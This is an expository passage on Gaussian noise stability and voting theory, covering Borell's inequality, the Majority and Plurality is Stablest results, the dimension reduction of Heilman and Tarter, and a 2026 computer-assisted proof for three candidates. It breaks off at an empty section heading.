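W = φ(v(X))·φ((v(Y) − ρv(X))/√(1 − ρ²)).

The weight W is positive. Multiplying out the squares in its exponent shows that it stays the same when X and Y trade places:

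W = (1/2π)·exp(−(v(X)² − 2ρv(X)v(Y) + v(Y)²)/(2(1 − ρ²))).

The expectation therefore also equals its mirror image, with X and Y swapped. Averaging the two versions turns the inner product into a square:

dR/dt = (ρ/√(1 − ρ²))·E[W·|∇v(X) − ∇v(Y)|²].

For positive ρ this is never negative, which proves the inequality. For negative ρ it is never positive, which proves the reversed one.

The formula also shows when equality holds. R is constant only if ∇v(X) = ∇v(Y) almost surely, so ∇v must be constant and v linear. A blurred set has this form only if the original set was a half-space, up to a set of measure zero. Half-spaces are therefore the only optimal sets, which Borell's original proof did not show. Essentially the same calculation works for two different sets, one for X and one for Y, and parallel half-spaces are again optimal.

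### Other proofs

Borell proved his inequality by rearranging a set into a half-space without lowering its noise stability. Isaksson and Mossel used rearrangement on high-dimensional spheres to extend the inequality to any number of equally correlated vectors. In their version, half-spaces maximise the probability that all the vectors land in the set. De, Mossel and Neeman started from an inequality about a single two-candidate vote, extended it to n votes by induction, and used the central limit theorem to carry it over to Gaussian space. Their method also proves Majority is Stablest directly.

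Eldan (2013), in *A two-sided estimate for the Gaussian noise stability deficit*, used stochastic calculus. The proof runs a Brownian motion until time 1 and tracks how the probability that it will end in A changes along the way. Heilman (2021), in *A Variational Proof of Robust Gaussian Noise Stability*, studied how noise stability changes when a set shifts slightly. Unlike the heat-flow and stochastic proofs, this approach has helped with partitions into more than two sets.

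### Unequal chances

For two candidates, the theorem survives without balance. Suppose candidate 1 must win with probability μ when the votes are random. The best low-influence rule is then majority with a shifted threshold: candidate 1 wins on reaching a number of votes chosen to make the probability μ. Write t = Φ^{−1}(μ) and let

Γ_ρ(μ) = P(ξ ≤ t and η ≤ t)

for ρ-correlated standard normal variables ξ and η. Mossel and colleagues proved that, for positive ρ, the probability that candidate 1 wins both counts is at most Γ_ρ(μ) + ε. The probability of the same winner is therefore at most 1 − 2μ + 2Γ_ρ(μ), plus an error of 2ε.

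For example, suppose the rule elects candidate 1 in one election in ten. In an electorate of a million, candidate 1 then needs about 500,641 votes instead of a bare majority. At ρ = 0.8, the winner is the same before and after corruption with probability about 0.91, compared with 0.82 if the two counts were unrelated.

The theorem also covers voters who choose among more than two options, as long as the question about the outcome is yes or no. It therefore limits the chance that a given candidate in a three-way race wins both counts. Under a balanced low-influence rule at ρ = 0.4, this chance is at most about 0.167 for each candidate, so the noise stability is at most about 0.502. Plurality achieves 0.489. The bound is slightly too high because three half-spaces of measure 1/3 cannot fit together to fill space.

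### How close a nearly optimal rule must be to a weighted majority

Many rules tie with majority in the limit, and all the known examples are *weighted majorities*. A weighted majority gives each voter a weight, which may be negative, and elects candidate 1 if the weighted total passes a threshold. This family includes simple majority, anti-majority and the shifted thresholds above. Mossel and Neeman showed that a low-influence rule with nearly optimal noise stability must be close to some weighted majority, meaning that the two rules disagree on only a small share of vote lists.

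Their argument starts from the formula for dR/dt. If the noise stability of a set falls short of the optimum by only δ, then R rises by only δ over the whole process, and its derivative must be small most of the time. The function v is then nearly linear, so the blurred set resembles a blurred half-space. The hard part is to undo the blurring without magnifying the error. They conclude that the set differs from a half-space by a set of measure at most a constant times δ^p, where

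p = (1 − ρ)(1 − ρ²)/(4(1 + 3ρ)).

The bound does not depend on the dimension, which is essential when each voter contributes a coordinate. But it is weak. At ρ = 0.5 the exponent is 0.0375, so the shortfall must shrink by a factor of about a hundred million to halve the guaranteed distance.

Eldan came close to the best possible exponent by comparing centres of mass. Among sets of a given measure, a half-space has its centre of mass furthest from the origin. The distance of a set from being a half-space can therefore be measured by the gap between the squared lengths of its centre-of-mass vector (the integral of x over the set) and that of a half-space of the same measure. Eldan proved that the shortfall in noise stability is proportional to this gap, up to a logarithmic factor and constants that depend on ρ and on the measure of the set. A set at distance d from its half-space therefore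 has a shortfall of at least order d²/log(1/d). Heilman removed the logarithm by using a measure of distance that gives less weight to points far from the origin.

In October 2026, Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, carried the sharper estimate over to voting rules. If every influence is at most τ and the noise stability is within η of the optimum, then the rule is within

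C√η + h(τ)

of a weighted majority, where C and h depend on ρ, and h(τ) tends to zero with τ. They prove this for negative ρ, where the optimum is the lowest noise stability, and they also give a version for positive ρ when each candidate's chance of winning is between 1/4 and 3/4. A shortfall one hundred times smaller now guarantees a distance ten times smaller, apart from the term h(τ). They needed this precision to count the nearly optimal ways of cutting certain graphs in two. The authors devised the strategy of the proof and used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to write out its technical details. It relies on Heilman's estimate; with Eldan's, √η becomes √(η log(1/η)).

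The square root is the best possible. Consider a rule that follows simple majority but elects the loser whenever the margin is below d√n, for some small d. It differs from simple majority in a share of elections of order d. Those elections are so close that the corrupted ballots are almost equally likely to favour either candidate, so reversing their results reduces stability only by order d².

Jones (2026), in *Regularity lemma for Gaussian polynomials*, found a much shorter proof that nearly optimal sets are close to half-spaces. The proof uses compactness, so it gives no explicit rate. Polynomials of bounded degree in Gaussian variables have well-behaved limits, which means that a sequence of sets with noise stability approaching the optimum must get arbitrarily close to the half-spaces. Jones credits the AI model GPT-6 Astra with suggesting how the current version constructs these limits.

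### Was simple majority the least stable?

In 1999, Benjamini and colleagues conjectured that simple majority is the *least* stable balanced weighted majority for any odd number of voters and any ρ between 0 and 1. This conjecture, called Majority is Least Stable, does not contradict Majority is Stablest, because weighted majorities need not have low influence. For example, a dictator rule and the majority of three named citizens are both weighted majorities, and both are more stable than a vote of the whole country. It was therefore reasonable to guess that equal weights would give the least stability.

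The guess is false, though only narrowly. Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi (2026) report in *When Majority Fails* that in 2013 Gopi found a counterexample for every odd number of voters from five up. With five voters, the counterexample is a weighted majority vote with weights 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. It differs from simple majority only when the two heavier voters outvote the other three.

Expanding each rule into products of votes shows why the weighted rule is less stable when ρ is small. The terms with a single vote then dominate, and their squared coefficients sum to 45/64 for simple majority but 44/64 for the weighted rule. At ρ = 0.2, simple majority returns the same winner with probability 0.5710 and the weighted rule with probability 0.5698. With all terms included, the weighted rule is less stable for ρ between 0 and 1/√5 (about 0.447) and more stable above that.

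Gopi had also shown that, for any fixed number of voters, the conjecture holds when ρ is close enough to 1. Kamath and colleagues found almost exactly how close it must be. When the number of voters n is odd and at least five, Gopi's example refutes the conjecture for positive ρ up to about 1 − 8/n², and the conjecture holds above roughly that value. With 101 voters, it fails for every positive ρ up to 0.9991 and holds above 0.9993. For any fixed ρ between 0 and 1, the conjecture therefore fails once there are enough voters. With three voters, it holds for every ρ between 0 and 1.

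The counterexamples are less stable than majority with the same number of voters, but not less stable than majority in the limit of very large electorates. At ρ = 0.2, both five-voter rules above have stability greater than the limiting value of 0.564. Gopi therefore proposed the weaker conjecture that, for an odd number of voters and positive ρ, every balanced weighted majority has noise stability at least 1 − arccos(ρ)/π. Kamath and colleagues endorse this conjecture, which remains open. If it is true, the same value is a lower bound for balanced weighted majorities and, up to ε, an upper bound for balanced low-influence rules.

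## How many dimensions the most stable partition needs

Borell's inequality settles the two-candidate case in every dimension. With three or more candidates, the number of dimensions is itself a difficulty, because the Standard Simplex Conjecture covers spaces with arbitrarily many dimensions. Neither a proof that the three sectors are the best partition of the plane nor a computer search through partitions of the plane would rule out a better partition in higher dimensions.

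Using more dimensions can make a partition more stable. Three sectors, which need two directions, are more stable than three parallel strips, which need only one. It isn't clear whether further directions would help more. For fixed k, ρ and measures of the k sets, let α_N be the highest noise stability of any such partition of N-dimensional space. α_N cannot fall as N grows, because a partition can ignore the extra coordinates, and it cannot exceed 1, so it tends to a limit. De, Mossel and Neeman (2017), in *Noise Stability is Computable and approximately Low-Dimensional*, asked whether α_N reaches this limit at some finite N or only approaches it.

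In 2020, Heilman and Tarter proved that for 0 < ρ < 1, in any space of at least k − 1 dimensions, a most stable partition into k sets of fixed measures depends on only k − 1 directions. After a rotation, each set is a set in k − 1 dimensions extended unchanged along the remaining ones. So α_N stops growing at N = k − 1, which is two dimensions for three sets and three dimensions for four. They remark that this might seem intuitively true, since many inequalities about Gaussian measure have low-dimensional optimal sets, but nobody had proved it.

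The theorem also applies to elections, because Isaksson and Mossel's correspondence turns a partition of the plane into a voting rule that uses only two vote totals. With three candidates and positive ρ, some such rule is therefore as stable, up to ε, as any low-influence balanced rule.

### The condition on the boundary

Heilman and Tarter start from an optimal partition A_1, …, A_k and work out what it must look like. To show that one exists, they first allow fuzzy partitions, in which several sets can share a point. A compactness argument shows that an optimal fuzzy partition exists. For positive ρ, noise stability is a convex function of the shares, so some ordinary partition is equally stable. Its boundaries are smooth surfaces, apart from a negligible part.

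For ρ-correlated Gaussian vectors X and Y, let p_j(x) be the probability that Y lands in A_j when X = x:

p_j(x) = P(ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·Z ∈ A_j).

In an optimal partition, the difference p_i − p_j must be constant along the boundary between A_i and A_j. Suppose it were not. Then for some number c there would be a small patch U in A_i where the difference is below c, and a patch W of equal measure in A_j where it is above c. Swap the two patches, and let g be 1 on W, −1 on U and 0 elsewhere. The noise stability changes by

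2E[g(X)(p_i(X) − p_j(X))] + 2E[g(X)g(Y)].

The first term is positive because of how we chose the patches. The second cannot be negative when ρ is positive, since it is a sum of squares multiplied by powers of ρ. The swap would therefore improve an optimal partition, which is impossible.

This is called the *first variation* condition because it comes from the first-order effect of moving a boundary. Since p_i − p_j equals a constant, c_ij, along the boundary, its gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. The gradient points into A_i, so moving X deeper into A_i raises the chance that Y lands there rather than in A_j. Let h_ij(x) be the length of this gradient, which is positive except on a negligible part of the boundary.

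### Sliding the whole partition

Many partitions that are far from optimal also satisfy the boundary condition. One is the quadrant partition, which gives each of two candidates a pair of opposite quadrants. It comes from the rule that compares the majorities in two halves of the electorate. By symmetry, p_1 and p_2 are both 1/2 everywhere on its boundary, but at ρ = 0.8 its noise stability is only 0.674, compared with 0.795 for a half-space.

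Shifting this partition's vertical boundary from x_1 = 0 to x_1 = s, with the horizontal boundary fixed, keeps both sets at measure 1/2 but makes the partition more stable. The noise stability rises to 0.723 at s = 1 and approaches 0.795 as s grows. In the limit, the vertical boundary disappears and each set becomes a half-space.

Heilman and Tarter found that something similar happens to every partition that satisfies the first variation condition. Slide all k sets by a small vector w. At a fixed point x, this has the same effect on p_j as leaving the sets alone and moving x by −w/ρ, because Y is centred at ρx and not at x. A boundary point, however, moves along with the partition, from x to x + w. The new value of p_i − p_j there is therefore the old value at

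x + w − w/ρ = x − (1/ρ − 1)·w.

Where A_i advances into A_j, this old point lies inside A_i, so the new difference is greater than c_ij, which favors a further advance. Where A_i retreats, the new difference is less than c_ij, which favors a further retreat. A slide in any direction therefore favors sliding further in that direction.

The *second variation*, meaning the second derivative of noise stability as the partition moves, makes this exact. Let v be the direction of the slide, u_ij(x) the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary at x, and φ_N the Gaussian density. For slides that keep every set's measure fixed to first order, the second derivative is

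2(1/ρ − 1) · Σ_{i<j} ∫ h_ij(x)·(v·u_ij(x))²·φ_N(x) dx,

where each integral runs over the boundary between A_i and A_j. A small correction to the movement keeps the measures exactly fixed, and the formula already takes account of it. For ρ between 0 and 1, no part of this expression can be negative.

The argument depends on the factor 1/ρ − 1. Heilman and Tarter compare this with ordinary heat flow in a space without the Gaussian weighting, where Y is centred at x. There a slide changes nothing, so the second derivative is zero and the argument gives no information.

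### Counting the directions

Only slides that preserve the Gaussian measure of every A_i are permitted. Let m_i, the centre-of-mass vector of A_i, be the integral of x over A_i with Gaussian weight. Sliding A_i along v changes its measure at the rate −v·m_i, so the permitted directions are those perpendicular to all of m_1, …, m_k. These k vectors add up to zero, because a standard Gaussian vector has mean zero, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions. In N-dimensional space, at least N − k + 1 independent directions are therefore permitted.

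For any permitted direction v, the second derivative along v cannot be positive, because the partition is optimal, and the formula shows it cannot be negative. It must therefore be zero, which forces v·u_ij(x) = 0 at essentially every boundary point. All the boundaries then run parallel to v, so sliding the partition along v does not change it. The partition can vary only in the directions spanned by the centre-of-mass vectors, which span at most k − 1 dimensions.

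In the quadrant example, both centre-of-mass vectors are zero, so every slide is permitted. An optimal partition with zero vectors would have to be flat in every direction, which is impossible if it has a boundary. This shows, without numerical calculation, that the quadrants are not optimal.

With two sets, the most stable partition depends on a single direction. Heilman and Tarter describe this as almost a new proof of Borell's inequality, since it reduces the inequality to a problem on a line. One must still show that a half-line is more stable than, say, a collection of separate intervals.

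### Negative correlations

For negative ρ, the aim is to minimise noise stability. The convexity argument, which is the first step, fails because E[g(X)g(Y)] can now have either sign, and it is not clear in advance that a least stable partition exists.

Heilman and Tarter avoid this problem by using pairs of partitions. If X and Y have correlation ρ = −σ, with σ > 0, then X and −Y have correlation σ, and Y lies in A_i exactly when −Y lies in the mirror image of A_i. The original problem is therefore a special case of a problem with positive correlation, in which two partitions A and B, with A_i and B_i of equal measure for each i, are chosen to minimise the probability that X lands in A_i and Y in B_i for the same i. Without the equal-measure requirement, A could give all of space to candidate 1 and B all of it to candidate 2, and the two winners would never match.

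This probability is linear in each partition when the other stays fixed, so a minimising pair exists. The sliding argument then works with the signs reversed. When both partitions slide together, the second derivative contains the negative factor 1 − 1/σ. The second derivative cannot be negative at a minimum, so the boundaries must again be flat in every permitted direction.

But Heilman and Tarter fixed the measures of all the sets in both partitions, which imposes more conditions on a slide, namely 2(k − 1). Their theorem for negative ρ therefore leaves 2k − 2 dimensions. For three sets that is four dimensions, too many for an argument in the plane.

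Heilman (2022), in *Hyperstable Sets with Voting and Algorithmic Hardness Applications*, relaxed the constraint so that A_i and B_i must still have equal measure, but that measure may change. This suits the conjecture, which does not require balance when ρ is negative, and it halves the number of conditions on a slide. Two dimensions are then enough for three sets. Heilman's 2026 proof for three candidates uses this sharper version to reduce the case of negative ρ to the plane.

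### Computing the best stability to any accuracy

Before the exact answer was known, De and colleagues found an approximate one. Because α_N tends to a limit, some finite dimension must come within ε of it, but convergence alone doesn't identify that dimension. They gave an explicit formula for a dimension n_0 that depends only on k, ρ and ε. For any partition in any number of dimensions, there is a partition in n_0 dimensions whose measures differ from the original's by at most ε in total and whose noise stability is at most ε lower.

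The proof first improves the given partition by reassigning each point x to the set with the largest p_i(x) − z_i, where the offsets z_i keep the measures unchanged. Let S_old and S_new be the noise stabilities before and after, and let M be the probability that X lands in a new set and Y in the old set with the same label. Among all partitions with the given measures, the new one maximizes the probability that X's label matches the label of Y in the old partition, so M ≥ S_old. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives M ≤ √(S_old · S_new), so S_new ≥ S_old. On the boundary between new sets i and j, p_i − p_j = z_i − z_j. This has the same form as the first variation condition, except that the p_i still come from the old partition.

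De and colleagues show that small random changes to the offsets limit the average area of the new boundaries, which could otherwise be very large. A partition with limited boundary area has little weight in its high-degree terms, so the signs of k polynomials of bounded degree describe it almost exactly.

The remaining step is to reduce the number of variables. De and colleagues break the polynomials into a bounded number of simpler ones, each of which behaves nearly like a normal variable, and then rebuild these in fewer dimensions with almost the same correlations. They compare this step to the fact that any k vectors, whatever their dimension, can be replaced by k vectors in k dimensions with the same inner products.

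A finite list of polynomials approximates all those of bounded degree in n_0 variables, so a computer could in principle search the list. The result also lets one compute, for any desired chances of winning, a voting rule with small influences whose noise stability is within a small error of the best possible.

The search is hopeless in practice because the bound on n_0 grows like the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows even a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the input. In *Dimension Reduction for Polynomials over Gaussian Space and Applications*, Ghazi, Kamath and Raghavendra (2017) reduced the bound to an exponential of a polynomial in k, 1/(1 − ρ) and 1/ε. They used an analogue of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which states that a random projection to far fewer dimensions nearly preserves distances between points. In their version, the projection nearly preserves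 correlations between low-degree polynomials.

Ghazi and colleagues reached this bound by studying the more general problem of which joint distributions of outputs two players can produce without communicating. Given a sequence of correlated random pairs, each player sees one member of every pair and must output one of k symbols. Noise stability is the case in which both players see Gaussian variables, follow the same rule and try to agree. Ghazi and colleagues also noted that the question of an exact finite dimension was still open.

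| Result | Correlation | Dimensions that suffice for k sets | For three sets | Loss of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De and colleagues | positive | explicit, with Ackermann-type growth | depends on ρ and ε | up to ε |
| Ghazi and colleagues | positive | exponential of a polynomial in k, 1/(1 − ρ) and 1/ε | depends on ρ and ε | up to ε |
| Heilman and Tarter | positive | k − 1 | 2 | none |
| Heilman and Tarter, with pairs | negative | 2k − 2 | 4 | none |

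The approximate theorems are still useful because the exact theorem fixes the number of dimensions but provides no list of partitions to search, and even the plane has infinitely many. The first part of De and colleagues' argument provides such a list by limiting the degree of the polynomials without changing the dimension. For three candidates and positive ρ, the two results together reduce the problem to a search over three polynomials of bounded degree in two variables.

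### Three sets in the plane

Such a search could refute the conjecture at a given ρ but could not prove it. If some partition beat the three sectors, a search with small enough ε would find one that does. If the sectors are optimal, the search can show only that no partition beats them by more than ε, however small ε is.

The variation conditions do not single out the sectors either. Three parallel strips of equal measure pass both tests in the dimension theorem, although they are less stable than the sectors. Each p_j depends only on the coordinate that runs across the strips, so p_i − p_j is constant on each boundary line. The centre-of-mass vectors all point across the strips, so the only permitted slide is along the strips, which leaves the partition unchanged.

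The dimension theorem also applies to sets of unequal measure, for which Heilman, Mossel and Neeman had already used the boundary condition to show that no shifted simplex partition is optimal. A proof that the sectors are best must therefore use the equality of the three measures, which the dimension theorem does not use. Heilman had a separate argument for the plane that does use it, valid when ρ is positive but extremely small. Heilman and Tarter combined that argument with their dimension theorem to prove the first case of Plurality is Stablest for three candidates at fixed correlations.

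## Three candidates with equal chances

For positive correlations, the dimension theorem reduces the three-candidate case to whether three 120-degree sectors are the most stable way to divide the plane into three sets of equal Gaussian measure. Heilman proved in 2026 that they are for positive correlations up to 2/5, and that they are the least stable for every negative correlation possible in a three-candidate election. The theorem does not cover elections with rare errors, where ρ is close to 1, although these are the elections of most interest.

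### How stable plurality is

The closed formula for plurality's limiting noise stability with three candidates can be written as

L = 3 · [1/9 + (arccos(−ρ)² − arccos(ρ/2)²)/(4π²)].

The bracket is the probability that candidate 1 wins both the original and the corrupted count, and the factor 3 accounts for the other two candidates.

The formula comes from asking how fast this probability grows with ρ. Candidate 1 wins both counts if X and Y both lie in the first sector. A sector has two edges, so X must be on the correct side of two lines, and so must Y. That makes four normal variables that all have to be positive. By a standard identity for such variables, the growth rate is a sum over pairs, each consisting of one edge for X and one edge for Y. Each pair contributes the product of three factors:

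- the rate at which the correlation between the two variables grows with ρ;
- their joint density at zero, where both points sit exactly on their lines;
- the probability that both points are then on the correct side of their other lines.

If X and Y are on the same edge, the correlation is ρ and the factors are 1, 1/(2π√(1 − ρ²)) and arccos(−ρ)/(2π). If they are on different edges, the correlation is ρ/2 and the factors are 1/2, 1/(2π√(1 − ρ²/4)) and arccos(ρ/2)/(2π). Each case occurs twice, so the growth rate is

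arccos(−ρ)/(2π²√(1 − ρ²)) + arccos(ρ/2)/(4π²√(1 − ρ²/4)).

The first term is the derivative of arccos(−ρ)²/(4π²), and the second is the derivative of −arccos(ρ/2)²/(4π²). At ρ = 0 the two counts are independent, so candidate 1 wins both with probability 1/9, which determines the constant of integration.

The formula gives the right values at the ends of the range. At ρ = 0 both arccosines are π/2, so they cancel and L = 1/3. At ρ = 1 they are π and π/3, so the fraction is (8π²/9)/(4π²) = 2/9 and L = 3 · (1/9 + 2/9) = 1.

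| Correlation ρ | Plurality, three candidates | Dictator | Upper bound from Borell's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.373 |
| 0.4 | 0.489 | 0.600 | 0.502 |
| 0.6 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.599 |
| 0.8 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.721 |
| 0.9 | 0.791 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| 0.99 | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.938 |

At ρ = 0.9, plurality changes its winner in about one election in five, while a dictator rule does so in one in fifteen. The last column gives a bound found by applying the two-candidate theorem to each candidate separately, as in the example at ρ = 0.4 in the section on two candidates. No balanced low-influence rule can do appreciably better than this bound at any correlation, whether or not the conjecture is true.

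When a small share s of the ballots is redrawn, the winner under plurality changes with probability about 0.68√s, which is one and a half times the probability for two candidates. The ratio reflects the length of the boundaries, because three sectors meet along three half-lines from the origin, while two half-planes meet along a full line, which is two half-lines.

### From ten billion zeros to 2/5

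Very small correlations came first, because there a simpler problem nearly decides the matter. Let m_1, m_2 and m_3 be the centre-of-mass vectors of three sets of equal measure. The noise stability of the partition is

1/3 + ρ · (|m_1|² + |m_2|² + |m_3|²) + terms of order ρ².

Khot and Naor proved in 2008 that the sum in brackets is at most 9/(8π), or about 0.358, for any partition into three sets. The three sectors, which look like a propeller, reach this value, and *On the Propeller Conjecture* (Heilman, 2026) shows that no essentially different partition does. So the sectors are the best partition to first order in ρ.

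This does not yet prove anything at a fixed ρ, because a rival partition could have a slightly smaller first-order term and make up for it with larger terms of order ρ². A proof must also show that every partition with a nearly optimal first-order term is close to the sectors, and then that the sectors are the best of these partitions. The 2020 theorem of Heilman and Tarter uses an argument of this kind and covers correlations between 0 and a constant ρ_0. According to *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10*, the result reached only correlations of at most 10 to the power −10^10, which is a decimal point followed by about ten billion zeros and then a 1.

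That 2023 paper extended the range to −1/43 < ρ < 1/10, the first range to include negative correlations. Heilman extended it again in August 2026. The theorem concerns ρ-correlated standard Gaussian vectors X and Y in two or more dimensions, and a partition of the space into three sets.

- For −1/2 ≤ ρ < 0, the probability that X and Y fall in the same set is at least L, whatever the measures of the three sets.
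- For 0 < ρ ≤ 2/5, this probability is at most L if each set has Gaussian measure 1/3.

In the plane, equality holds only for the three sectors, up to rotation, relabelling and changes of measure zero.

This proves Plurality is Stablest for three candidates at every correlation ρ from −1/2 to 2/5, by the equivalence between Gaussian partitions and voting rules. When ρ is positive, the result also assumes that the candidates have equal chances of winning.

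At ρ = 2/5, a ballot stays the same with probability 0.6, so the theorem covers positive correlations only when at least 40% of the ballots change.

In late October 2026, Heilman still described the three-set conjecture as verified for "a majority of correlation parameters". That is accurate for elections, where the proved interval covers 60% of the possible correlations (0.9 out of 1.5). The Gaussian conjecture also includes correlations between −1 and −1/2, and the theorem covers 45% of that full range.

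### Why the proofs for two candidates do not carry over

Borell's method rearranges each set into a half-space. Three half-spaces of measure 1/3 cannot partition the space, so the method gives only the upper bounds in the table. No partition reaches these bounds when 0 < ρ < 1.

The heat-flow proof by Mossel and Neeman fails to extend to three sets for a different reason. It compares the blurred set at each point with a half-space whose measure varies from point to point, so it requires the best set of every measure. With three sets, each point carries a probability distribution over three candidates, and a direct analogue would require the best partition for every such distribution. Nobody knows these partitions, and the natural guess, sectors with their common corner moved off centre, is wrong.

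A proof for three candidates therefore has to use the equal measures from the start and rearrange the pieces so that they still fit together. Heilman met both requirements by dividing the plane into circles around the origin. The idea of averaging over spheres came from Hwang, Neeman and colleagues, who had used it in a proof about a quantum version of graph cutting that turned out to contain an error. Heilman already used circles in the 2023 paper, and the new contribution in 2026 is much sharper estimates.

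### Rearranging the sets on each circle

Take positive ρ first. Describe X by its direction and by the number t for which its distance from the origin is √(2t), and describe Y in the same way with a number s. Both t and s follow the exponential distribution with mean 1, and the correlation between them is only ρ². The directions are more closely linked. Given t and s, the angle u between X and Y has density

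e^{a cos u}/I_0(a), where a = 2ρ√(ts)/(1 − ρ²),

relative to a uniformly random angle, and I_0(a) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. At a = 0 the two directions are independent. As a grows, they draw together.

For each candidate i, let p_i(t) be the share of the circle of radius √(2t) that belongs to A_i. The three shares add up to 1 on every circle. Because the partition is balanced, each share averages 1/3 over the random value of t.

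With two circles fixed, X lands at a random place on one and Y on the other. If A_i occupies a share p of the first circle and a share q of the second, the probability that both points land in A_i is greatest when A_i is a single arc on each circle and the two arcs are centred on the same direction. This is the circular version of Riesz's rearrangement inequality. For example, if candidate 1 holds two opposite 60-degree arcs on every circle, merging them into one 120-degree arc makes it more likely that both points land in the set.

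Heilman applies this to each of the three sets separately. The resulting arcs may overlap, but the upper bound still holds because each rearrangement can only raise it. The sectors themselves don't change, because each is already an arc of share 1/3 with the same centre on every circle. Arcs have an advantage over half-spaces here because three arcs of one third each fit together on a circle.

Write C_a(p, q) for the probability that both points land in two such arcs of shares p and q. The noise stability of any partition is then at most the average, over t and s, of

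C_a(p_1(t), p_1(s)) + C_a(p_2(t), p_2(s)) + C_a(p_3(t), p_3(s)).

If all shares equal 1/3 on every circle, this average is L. The average depends only on the shares, not on the shapes of the sets. The proof must still show that giving a candidate more than a third of some circles and less than a third of others cannot raise the average above L.

Concentric rings are the extreme case, in which each circle belongs entirely to one candidate. Their noise stability depends only on the correlation between t and s, and is at most 1/3 + (2/3)ρ². At ρ = 0.4 this bound is 0.44, well below the 0.489 of the sectors. But the bound exceeds L once ρ is somewhat above 0.6, and from there this comparison no longer shows that the sectors are more stable.

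### An inequality for arcs

Let x_i = p_i − 1/3 and y_i = q_i − 1/3 be the amounts by which the shares on the two circles differ from a third. Heilman bounds the sum of the three terms by a quadratic expression in these differences:

Σ C_a(p_i, q_i) ≤ 3c + b · Σ x_i y_i − w · Σ (x_i² + y_i²).

Here c = C_a(1/3, 1/3), b = 4c′ − 3c and w = 3c − c′, where c′ is the rate at which C_a grows when one of two arcs of share 1/3 gets longer. All four depend on a. The b term is a bonus for the two circles differing from equal shares in the same direction, and the w term is a penalty for any difference from equal shares. At a = 0 the directions are independent, b = 1, w = 0, and the two sides are equal.

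The proof deals with one candidate at a time. It is enough to show that

C_a(p, q) ≤ b·pq + w·[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]

for all p and q between 0 and 1. Adding this over the three candidates and using the fact that the shares sum to 1 gives the quadratic bound.

Let D(p, q) be the left side minus the right. D is never positive on the edges of the unit square, so if it were positive anywhere, it would have a positive maximum inside the square. A critical point with p ≠ q can't be a maximum, because D curves upward there as p rises and q falls by the same amount. Any positive maximum must therefore lie on the diagonal p = q. On the diagonal, D is zero at p = 0, zero with slope zero at p = 1/3, and at most zero at p = 1. The curve along the diagonal bends upward, then downward, then upward again, and 1/3 lies in the middle stretch. A curve that bends downward never rises above its tangent, and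 the tangent at 1/3 is zero everywhere, so D ≤ 0 on the middle stretch. On each outer stretch, the curve never rises above the chord between its endpoints, where D is at most zero, so D ≤ 0 there too.

This inequality alone is too weak for the range Heilman wanted. To improve it, one splits off the simplest part of the dependence on the angle:

e^{a cos u} = e^{−a}·[1 + a(1 + cos u)] + a remainder.

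The argument above still handles the constant and the remainder. For the single cosine, the probabilities are explicit products of sines, and one can treat the three candidates together instead of one at a time. The key fact is that any three shares m_1, m_2, m_3 that add up to 1 satisfy

3 + 2·Σ cos(2πm_i) ≥ 6·Σ (m_i − 1/3)².

As a result, the bonus coefficient falls from b to b − 4δ and the penalty coefficient rises from w to w + δ, where δ is about 0.045·a·e^{−a}/I_0(a). For small a, the penalty coefficient rises by half, from about 0.090a to about 0.135a.

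The two terms have opposite effects, as the following example shows. For two circles with t = s = 1 and ρ = 0.4, a is about 0.95, and under the sectors X and Y fall in the same set with probability 0.540. If candidate 1 instead holds half of each circle and the other two candidates hold a quarter each, this probability rises by at most 0.039, by the improved inequality. If candidate 1 holds half of one circle but only a sixth of the other, and the other two candidates split the rest, the probability falls by at least 0.058.

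### Averaging over the radius

A balanced partition cannot favour candidate 1 on every circle, so it has to include pairs of circles of both kinds. To weigh them, average the improved inequality over t and s. For a function x of the radius variable, define

Q(x) = the average of (b − 4δ)·x(t)x(s),

R(x) = the average of 2(w + δ)·x(t)².

The noise stability of the partition then exceeds L by at most

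[Q(x_1) − R(x_1)] + [Q(x_2) − R(x_2)] + [Q(x_3) − R(x_3)],

where x_i(t) = p_i(t) − 1/3. The theorem for positive ρ follows if Q(x) ≤ R(x) for every function x whose average is zero. The condition on the average is where balance enters the proof. Without it, a partition that gives the whole plane to candidate 1 would make the sum positive.

The exponential densities of t and s turn both averages into integrals:

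Q(x) = ∫∫ K(t, s)·x(t)x(s)·e^{−t−s} dt ds,

R(x) = 2·∫ J(t)·x(t)²·e^{−t} dt.

The function K combines the bonus coefficient with the joint distribution of t and s, and J(t) is the average penalty coefficient given t. K defines an integral operator, which turns one function of the radius into another. The proof must show that the size of this operator, measured relative to J, is below 2 on functions with average zero.

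By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Q(x) is at most h·∫ J(t)·x(t)²·e^{−t} dt, where

h² = ∫∫ [K(t, s) − ℓ(t) − ℓ(s)]²/(J(t)J(s)) · e^{−t−s} dt ds.

Any function ℓ gives a valid bound, because subtracting ℓ(t) + ℓ(s) from K does not change Q(x) when x has average zero. A good choice makes h much smaller. Heilman uses a polynomial of degree four in √t whose coefficients depend on ρ.

### What the computer checks

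Heilman proves everything up to this point by hand. The proof relies on a computer program for the remaining claim, that h² < 4 for every ρ from 1/10 to 2/5. Heilman's 2023 theorem already covers smaller positive correlations.

The program has to cover the whole interval of correlations ρ, because nobody has found a monotone dependence on ρ that would extend a result at one value to its neighbours. It starts with thirty slices of width 0.01. For each slice, it divides a square of side 7, with coordinates √t and √s, into a 1,600 by 1,600 grid of boxes. On each box it takes the largest possible numerator and the smallest possible denominator over all ρ in the slice, then adds up the results. If the total is 4 or more, it cuts the slice in half and tries again. A separate hand estimate shows that the region outside the square contributes less than one millionth.

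Rounding errors cannot invalidate the result, because the program uses interval arithmetic. It stores each number as a pair of bounds that enclose the true value and rounds them outward at every step, so imprecision can only make the final bound larger.

The program accepted 90 slices in under two and a half minutes, and the largest value it certified for h² was 3.9993. This is close to 4 partly because the program stops refining a slice as soon as its bound drops below 4. The inequality needs no margin. Heilman credits ChatGPT 5.6 with helping to prepare the paper, including producing this certificate and the corresponding one for negative correlations.

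### Negative correlations

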